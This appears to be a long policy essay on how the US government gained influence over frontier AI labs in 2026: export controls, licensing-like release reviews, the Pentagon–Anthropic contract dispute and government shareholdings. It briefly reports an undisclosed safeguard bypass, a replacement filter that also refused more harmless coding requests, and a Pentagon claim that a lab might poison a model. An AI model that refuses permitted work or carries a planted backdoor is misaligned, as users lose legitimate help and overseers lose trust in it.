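The two sides disagree about how dangerous it was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the bypass could help turn the model into a cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass revealed only routine defensive abilities, and that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws in the company's tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic's tests are right, it is hard to see why only its models needed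 a licence.

Commerce's legal argument was also weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before applied that rule to all foreigners. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that advice was still on its website.

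A person using Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this argument probably wouldn't persuade a court. The same rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

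Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government, at least on the law. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face, because the export rules define technology to include information necessary for using controlled equipment, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. That would support controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. He also observes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if Commerce already had the power. Under Justice Jackson's guide, a court that rejected Commerce's reading of the statute would find that the department had acted while Congress was still undecided.

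Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a judge little to decide. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision to impose the controls and that the law did not require them to. Commerce could therefore withdraw two of the world's most capable models from everyone on its own, at least temporarily.

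Commerce exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work beside the testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce's letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal.

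### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

Before the government's intervention over Anthropic had ended, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, called the limited preview a short-term step and objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default".

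OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, after further tests by Commerce. Its technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman, in an interview that day, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries. Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

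Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers that denial empty. He made his case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the think tank, and used the same label in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare. He argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks no single step amounts to a licence, but that together they do. OpenAI had seen Commerce shut down its rival's models two weeks earlier, so its agreement is weak evidence of whether it felt free to refuse.

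Like Conner, Adam Thierer of the right-leaning R Street Institute spoke of a "de facto licensing regime", in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. By mid-July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

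The description is accurate for Anthropic, which needed an actual licence for 18 days. Whether it is accurate for OpenAI depends on what would have happened after a refusal, which nobody tested. The word "licensing" is too generous in one respect, because the companies had to negotiate, whereas a licensing system normally has published criteria and a company that meets them can expect its licence. Many critics accept the underlying power. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models days before the letter arrived.

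The administration finished the details of its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish them. Axios reported that models under review would stay in high-security storage, with detailed records of who used them, and that several offices would share the work. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) added that the framework does not restrict open models after their release, and quoted a source who thought it relied on companies wanting the government's "good graces". Chinese developers have no such motive, so the framework weighs most heavily on the American labs that already cooperate.

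### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon, whose researchers had set off the June dispute, did not sign. At first the accord contained safety promises without dates. Five days after the signing, *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, would lead the AI task force with the director of national intelligence.

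The task force set the deadlines when it met the companies on 3 December. Besides hiring an outside auditor, each company must by 31 December form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, Faisal reported. The task force also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

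Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under it. After June, though, the companies know that officials have other ways to pressure them. The accord is closer to ordinary regulation than the export letter was, since its terms are the same for all six companies and it leaves each to run its own business. Its weakness is that a company can stop complying whenever it thinks it can withstand the political consequences.

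### Which decisions moved

The clearest change is in model releases, one of the six questions that separate fusion from contracting. Anthropic could not resume selling its models without Commerce's consent, and OpenAI behaved as if it needed consent too. Commerce has kept the option of requiring Anthropic to get its consent again. It is uncertain whether the government now has a permanent veto over other labs' releases, because the administration denies having one.

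The government gained some control over permitted uses. Officials helped decide who could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 during the restricted periods, and the filter that ended Anthropic's dispute changed what ordinary customers could do with Fable 5. The labs still write their own rules for nearly everything else.

The labs still decided what to train. The government came closest to interfering when it banned Anthropic's foreign employees from using the new models, which Rozenshtein thought might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The labs also kept their weights, although the secure storage in the August scheme could give the government some temporary control over them. Nor did the government choose who ran the labs. Commerce did address its letter of 30 June to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei, whom the administration had criticised,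 but Spencer Fane interprets this as a way of negotiating around a political quarrel.

The labs would find it difficult to leave the United States, where they have their staff, data centres and many of their customers, but so would any American company that dislikes a regulation. The government could have stopped dealing with either lab with little disruption to most of its agencies. Fusion requires three shared rights, and in 2026 only one was clearly shared and another partly shared.

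The officials who held the veto in June and July came mostly from the White House and the Commerce Department, a civilian department that was using a national security power. The executive order, however, lets the NSA's director decide which models count as covered. If labs come to treat that decision as the start of a compulsory wait, an intelligence agency will regularly help decide when the public gets a new model.

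## Can a lab refuse? The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, before the June export letter about who decides on a model's release, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who decides how a model may be used. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the consequences are the best evidence so far on whether an American lab can turn down the military and stay in business.

### Claude in classified systems

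US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models through Palantir in November 2024, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that could analyse top secret documents. The Pentagon also gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

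Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public. Judge Rita Lin recounted in the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that by January 2026 the military terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. It could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed it.

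Claude also reportedly ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps the military find and choose targets. Newsweek reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military says humans make the final decisions. In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about a US strike that had killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. He said Anthropic didn't know whether Claude was involved, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. Anthropic's two narrow refusals therefore left the military free to use Claude for targeting as long as a person made the decision.

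### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft clauses by email. In January Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule.

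Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's wording. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military can't do without it. The Pentagon never invoked the Act.

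Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth followed with a post barring any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Press accounts describe a deal without the constraints Anthropic had sought, though OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of court cases.

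### Two designations and two courts

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, each declaring it a supply chain risk under a different law. One relied on section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed in 2010 to keep sabotaged equipment out of national security systems, and which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The other relied on section 4713 of the procurement code, from a 2018 law, which is easier to apply to an American company because it covers similar interference by "any person". Challenges to the two designations go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

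The Pentagon's evidence for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Two days after the memo's date, he wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

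On 26 March Judge Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation while the San Francisco case continued. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The Pentagon's chief technology officer responded that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. He was partly right, because the section 4713 designation was outside her case.

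Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend that designation. Three judges refused in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April. They had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful, and they called Anthropic's challenges "substantial". But they thought the likely financial harm to one company mattered less than the harm of making the military keep "an unwanted vendor" during a war. Anthropic was therefore shut out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, but other agencies could still buy from it and defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

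In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it the notice and chance to respond that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment had come from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

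The government had also narrowed its case by then. Its lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors, and they no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. They argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that, and that the Pentagon tested each new Claude model before using it. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled against the company on claims involving several agencies that had taken no final action.

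On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude posed a national security risk. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Rao joined it. Both had worried at the May hearing that nobody can fully predict what a model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She had seen no evidence of malice by Anthropic and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

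OpenAI's models are blackboxes too, and the Pentagon still bought them, so unpredictability can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic differed in refusing the contract terms and in the quarrel that followed.

The two courts' rulings are partly compatible. They concern different statutes, and the measure that survived roughly amounts to the Pentagon no longer buying from Anthropic, which Lin had always accepted it could do. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because Lin found illegal retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that Hegseth had stayed within his constitutional limits. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in mid-November. The government was expected to fight Lin's August ruling too, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were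 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Its appeal against her March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

| Measure | What it did | Status after the autumn rulings |
|---|---|---|
| President's order, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin has barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors, 27 February | Told military suppliers to end all business with Anthropic | Lin has blocked it, and the government concedes it had no statutory basis |
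| Section 3252 designation, March | Excluded Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin has ruled it unlawful and blocked it |
| Section 4713 designation, March | Excludes Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | In force, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

No court has suspended the section 4713 designation, and the Pentagon acted on it. In early March it gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. By early October it had told the BBC that it no longer used Anthropic's products, including in Maven. It is unclear whether that statement covered the NSA's use of Mythos.

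### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's best argument is that it is undemocratic for a supplier to be able to forbid a lawful military operation. Voters choose a president, Congress passes laws and controls the budget, and the military acts within those laws. A supplier's veto would give a company's executives a power over national defence that nobody elected them to hold, and they could change their red lines whenever they liked.

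Michael claimed that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

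Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in either use Anthropic had refused: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two restrictions should have had little effect on its plans. But officials may reasonably have worried about disputes over borderline cases, or about every other supplier setting its own restrictions.

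Anthropic replied that it had never claimed a right to make military decisions. It offered a product on certain terms, as suppliers do, and was willing to lose the customer. It also knew more than the buyer about how its models fail. A promise to obey the law on surveillance gave it limited comfort, because its complaint was that the law had not caught up with AI. The executive branch's own lawyers also often decide in secret what counts as lawful.

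The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another company. It does little to justify telling a contractor to stop using Claude for customer service, or barring the National Endowment for the Arts from using it to design a website, two examples Lin gives. Anthropic's case is strongest against that wider punishment, and much weaker if it means the military must keep a supplier it no longer wants.

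### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, which was worth only a tiny fraction of its revenue. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that publicity from the dispute may even have helped the company, since Amodei had boasted to staff that its app was second in the App Store.

However, that is little evidence of what the government's full set of measures would have done. Anthropic estimated that they would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Hegseth's ban on contractors could have hurt Anthropic far more than the loss of government sales. Amazon and Google supply the military and also provide Anthropic with computing power. If they had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic might have been unable to train or run its models.

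Lin blocked that ban less than three weeks after Anthropic sued, so she gave little weight to the government's evidence that the company had prospered in the following months. Anthropic survived partly because she acted quickly, and a smaller lab might not have lasted even that long.

The Pentagon could also manage without Anthropic. Removing Claude took months, but OpenAI, Google and xAI were available as replacements. Fusion, as defined so far, means that neither side can leave easily, but here both did. The Pentagon gained more control over permitted uses by choosing suppliers who accepted its terms, while Anthropic kept its red lines and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

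The NSA's dealings with Anthropic suggest that this depended on having alternatives. The agency had no ready substitute for Mythos, and in that negotiation the government reportedly accepted a limit much like one the Pentagon had rejected a few months earlier. In April, the White House was discussing Mythos with Amodei while the Pentagon was still defending its claim that Anthropic could not be trusted.

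### Why one case doesn't settle the question

Some features of the dispute may not recur. Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in the posts that announced the penalties. Lin relied heavily on those words as evidence of motive. Another administration could exclude a lab for the same reason but say less, consult the right officials first and give a judge much less to fault.

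If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, it will also make it easier for the government to defend excluding a lab. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position. A lab that depends on defence work for half its income would have to consider this before refusing any Pentagon request.

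The balance could also shift in the lab's favour. In early 2026 several companies had models good enough for most of what the Pentagon wanted. If one lab moved well ahead, the government would lose more by excluding it and would have more reason to compel it. The Defense Production Act threat, which the courts have yet to consider, would then matter much more than it did in February.

Anthropic had a choice in February because the Pentagon was asking it to sign a contract, whereas the June export letter did not require its agreement.

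## US government shareholdings and state-backed AI ventures

The contract dispute and the export letter concerned what Anthropic could do with its models and didn't change who owned the company. But since mid-2025, the Trump administration has been acquiring shares in companies it considers important to national security. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the government held stakes of some kind in roughly 20 companies by June 2026. None was a frontier lab, but the deals show what this government asks for when it becomes an owner.

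### What a share gives its owner

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of any profit the company pays out, and the owner can gain by selling it for more than it cost. It usually carries a vote on board members and large mergers. It doesn't let the owner give orders to managers or see much more than the company's published accounts. A big shareholder may negotiate a board seat, which gives access to confidential papers and a say in choosing the chief executive. A veto normally requires special terms in the company's charter or a contract.

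Because a company can grant these rights separately, a government can own a large part of a business and control little of it, or the reverse. Governments usually get control without ownership through a golden share, which they have mostly used when privatising strategic companies. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, cite Britain's share in the arms maker BAE Systems and France's in Thales.

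### Intel: a tenth of the company and little say

In August 2025 the government agreed to take up to 433.3 million shares in the chip maker Intel. Intel (2025) put the price at $20.47 a share and the stake at 9.9%. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the financial regulator, the government would pay $8.87 billion. It had already promised to give Intel this money without taking shares in return. About $5.7 billion was from grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to subsidise American chip factories, and the rest was from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence.

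The Commerce Department, which holds the government's Intel shares, has to vote for the board's candidates and proposals unless a proposal would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. An official could try to interpret the second exception broadly, but on ordinary business Intel's directors in effect control the department's votes. SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025) reports that the stake also came without a board seat.

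The government did get some influence over whether Intel keeps majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. It received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The warrants expire after five years, and the government can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of the foundry business. Intel is still free to sell the business, but if it gave up its majority while its shares stood at $30, the government could gain about $2.4 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

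In exchange, the department released Intel from most of its obligations under the CHIPS grants, as far as the law allowed. The department had paid those grants as Intel reached agreed milestones, so officials may have had more formal influence over Intel's factories before the government became a shareholder. The government also put informal pressure on Intel before it owned any shares. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan kept his job after the two men met. It isn't obvious that owning shares would have made the demand any stronger.

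The legal basis for the deal is uncertain. The CHIPS Act gives Commerce wide freedom over the terms of its awards but doesn't expressly mention taking shares. Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could decide that the transaction was unauthorised. Intel, which makes 76% of its sales outside the United States, also warned that foreign governments might impose new restrictions on a company partly owned by the US government.

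### US Steel: a single share with a veto

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in 2023 to buy US Steel in a deal worth $14.9 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Under that agreement, US Steel issued the government one golden share. The share pays no dividends, carries no ordinary votes and cannot be transferred, so it has almost no financial value.

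The US government's golden share in US Steel lets it appoint and remove one director. The government can also stop the company from moving its headquarters, sending production abroad, buying certain competitors, cutting promised investment or closing some of its plants. It used the last of these powers within months, after US Steel announced in September 2025 that it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, where 800 people worked. The administration vetoed the closure, and the company complied. The government also owns a tenth of Intel's shares, but they would give it no right to intervene in a similar closure.

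Trump (2025) stated in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* that he himself held the golden share, which makes this power unusually personal. He named a Commerce Department official to exercise its powers and appointed a lawyer from the same department as the director. The Republic's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout* reports that the power will pass to federal agencies under future presidents.

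The legal basis for the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel is section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which governs the review of foreign investment. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, considers this basis solid, largely because courts cannot review a president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security. The essay also praises the golden share's flexibility, because the company can try to persuade officials not to use their veto, whereas a standard agreement fixes in advance what the company may not do.

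One of the essay's defences of golden shares is that a company has to consent to them. US Steel's consent counts for less because its shareholders would have lost a $14.9 billion takeover if it had refused. David Plotinsky, who used to run the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, objected to the principle and told S&P Global, "It is not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews".

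A golden share is the form of government ownership that could bring a lab closest to fusion, because its vetoes could cover any important decision. With vetoes over large training runs, model releases and the choice of chief executive, the government would share control of all three, while private investors would keep all the profit. A large foreign investment in a lab would give the government an opening to seek a golden share, as Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel did.

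### MP Materials: the Pentagon as customer, lender and shareholder

MP Materials runs the only large rare earth mine in North America. Rare earths go into the strong magnets in missiles, drones and electric cars, and China dominates their production. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of the company's preferred stock, which the Pentagon can convert into ordinary shares, and agreed to invest up to $350 million more. Mason, Sainz and colleagues calculate in *Inside the MP Materials Deal* that the Pentagon's convertible stock and its warrant to buy more shares were together equal to 15% of the ordinary shares then in issue. The Pentagon also lent the company $150 million.

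The shares are probably the least important part of the deal. The Pentagon guarantees MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main product until the end of 2035. If the market price is $70, the Pentagon pays the remaining $40. Once a planned magnet factory in Texas reaches full capacity, the company will give the Pentagon 30% of any amount above $110. MP Materials' *Form 10-Q* (2026) records $42.3 million of income from this guarantee in the first three months of 2026, compared with revenue of $90.6 million. The Pentagon must also buy all the new factory's magnets, unless it approves their sale to someone else.

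In return, the company stopped selling to customers in China. It needs the Pentagon's consent to nominate a foreigner to its board and to make certain share or asset deals. The government could have secured nearly all of this by contract, without buying any shares.

Of the 2025 deals, this one comes closest to merging a company with the state. The military itself holds the shares and has a say in who may buy the magnets, and neither side can easily leave the deal for a decade. But the company's managers still run the mine, and the Pentagon doesn't choose who leads them.

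For the MP Materials deal, the Pentagon relied mainly on Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government pay for industrial capacity that national defence needs. The president must first find that industry cannot provide that capacity in time without help. Mason and colleagues describe the deal as a much more aggressive use of Title III than earlier ones, and MP Materials warned investors that someone might challenge it. It would be awkward for the president to make the required finding about frontier models, because private investors have been eager to fund them. The finding would be easier to make about power stations or secure data centres, and the government could attach similar conditions if a lab accepted help with those.

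### A cut of chip sales to China

The government can also take a share of a company's revenue without owning any of the company. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales in China of two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. The administration had earlier restricted these chips on national security grounds, according to TechTarget's *Trump fee for Nvidia, AMD China exports could face legal battle*, so the companies would in effect be paying for permission to sell them.

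No clear legal basis for the payment ever appeared. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials expected the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and former officials interviewed by Export Compliance Daily (2025) pointed out that the 2018 export control law also forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi complained that the deal made national security principles "negotiable for the right fee".

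The next arrangement was legally more complex. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to China if the government received 25%. The chips are made in Taiwan, so the administration required them to pass through the United States for a security review and charged a 25% import tariff. It exempted chips bound for American data centres and most other domestic uses. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) calls the legality of this arrangement debatable. The tariff rests on a 1962 law that lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security, but these chips seem to enter the country mainly so that the government can tax them before they leave.

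Defenders can reply that a company could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, which is a recognised aim of such tariffs. A court may never rule on these arguments, because the companies best placed to sue have little reason to. If they won, the government could refuse their licences.

The arrangement has raised very little money. By early 2026 Nvidia had made about $60 million from H20 sales under the new licences, and 15% of that would be about $9 million. Nvidia's sales forecast for the quarter ending in October 2026 included no revenue from data centre chips in China.

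| Deal | What the government can earn | What it can decide | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Gains and dividends on up to 9.9% of the shares | Very little, since it must usually vote with the board | CHIPS Act, which doesn't expressly mention shares |
| US Steel | Nothing | One director, and vetoes over closures, relocation and other decisions | Foreign investment review |
| MP Materials | Gains on a stake of up to about 15%, and 30% of high prices later | Consent to certain deals and foreign board nominees, and approval of some magnet sales | Title III of the Defense Production Act, with other funding laws |
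| Nvidia and AMD | 15% of some chip sales to China, later a 25% tariff | Nothing inside the companies, though it controls their export licences | None published at first, then a 1962 trade law |

### Stargate and the Genesis Mission

Government backing for an AI project can also mean little more than a president's appearance at its launch. On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump hosted Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle at the White House. They announced Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI. The initial money was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, rather than the US government.

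SoftBank took charge of Stargate's finances, with Masayoshi Son as chairman, and OpenAI of its operations. The government bought no shares and got no seat on the board. The companies choose the sites and the chips, and OpenAI decides what to train on them. President Trump's main offer was to use emergency powers to help the data centres get electricity. Officials can slow the project through permits and export rules, as they can with any company's data centres. Elon Musk, then one of the president's closest advisers, claimed within hours that the backers didn't have the money, which suggests that the White House was not running the venture.

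OpenAI came close to asking for a larger federal role that November, when its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the borrowing that pays for such data centres. She withdrew the remark after criticism, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, ruled out a federal bailout. A loan guarantee would have mattered more than the launch ceremony did, because a guarantor can set conditions and has a strong interest in keeping the borrower solvent.

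The US government directs the Genesis Mission through the Department of Energy, whose 17 national laboratories include the three responsible for nuclear weapons. President Trump created the mission by executive order in November 2025. The order required the department to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and to use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that can plan and run experiments. In the order, Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

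The energy secretary is responsible for running and securing the platform, and the president's science adviser coordinates the work with other agencies. The Energy Department picks the research problems, such as fusion power or new materials, and decides who may use its data. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. They can contribute models, chips and engineers.

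The Genesis Mission is therefore a loose consortium. A lab that joins still decides what general models to train, when to release them and who runs the company, and it can stop cooperating without losing its main business. That would change if the department began training its own frontier models with the labs' researchers, because the government would then hold the weights and decide what to train next. The order does not require the labs to help train such models.

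### The proposals for stakes in the labs

OpenAI was discussing public ownership before most politicians were. Lichtenberg reports that Altman had privately pitched a government stake to administration officials, and in April 2026 outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the growth AI produces. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would put the shares from his proposed 50% tax into a fund that would give the public dividends, votes and seats on the companies' boards. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) summarises Sanders's argument that the public should share in the proceeds because AI companies built their models from the work of writers and artists everywhere.

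On 5 June President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. Sacks, who had already left his White House post, had attacked the Sanders plan that morning, writing that nationalization would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward".

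The president was still pursuing the idea later in June, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026). In early July, Altman suggested that every leading lab give up a 5% stake, and *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) was among the reports that OpenAI might do so.

Anthropic showed no sign of offering the government shares, and Tech Times described the company in June as "sitting it out". Its reasons aren't clear. It may have objected to the idea or not wanted the government as a shareholder while it was suing the Pentagon.

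As of early December 2026, the federal government is not known to have taken a stake in any frontier lab, and Congress has not passed the Sanders bill. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expects some large public pension plans to profit from Anthropic's stock market listing long before any of these proposals takes effect. Teachers and firefighters may therefore own a small part of a frontier lab through their pensions before the federal government does, without any official gaining a say over the lab.

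A 5% stake without special rights would give the government little influence over what OpenAI trains or releases, because a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board. Under the Sanders bill, a fund would hold half the shares of every large AI company, plus board seats, making it the most powerful shareholder in each. Whoever appointed the fund's managers could influence several competing labs at once.

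### A public voice, or a partner in the profits?

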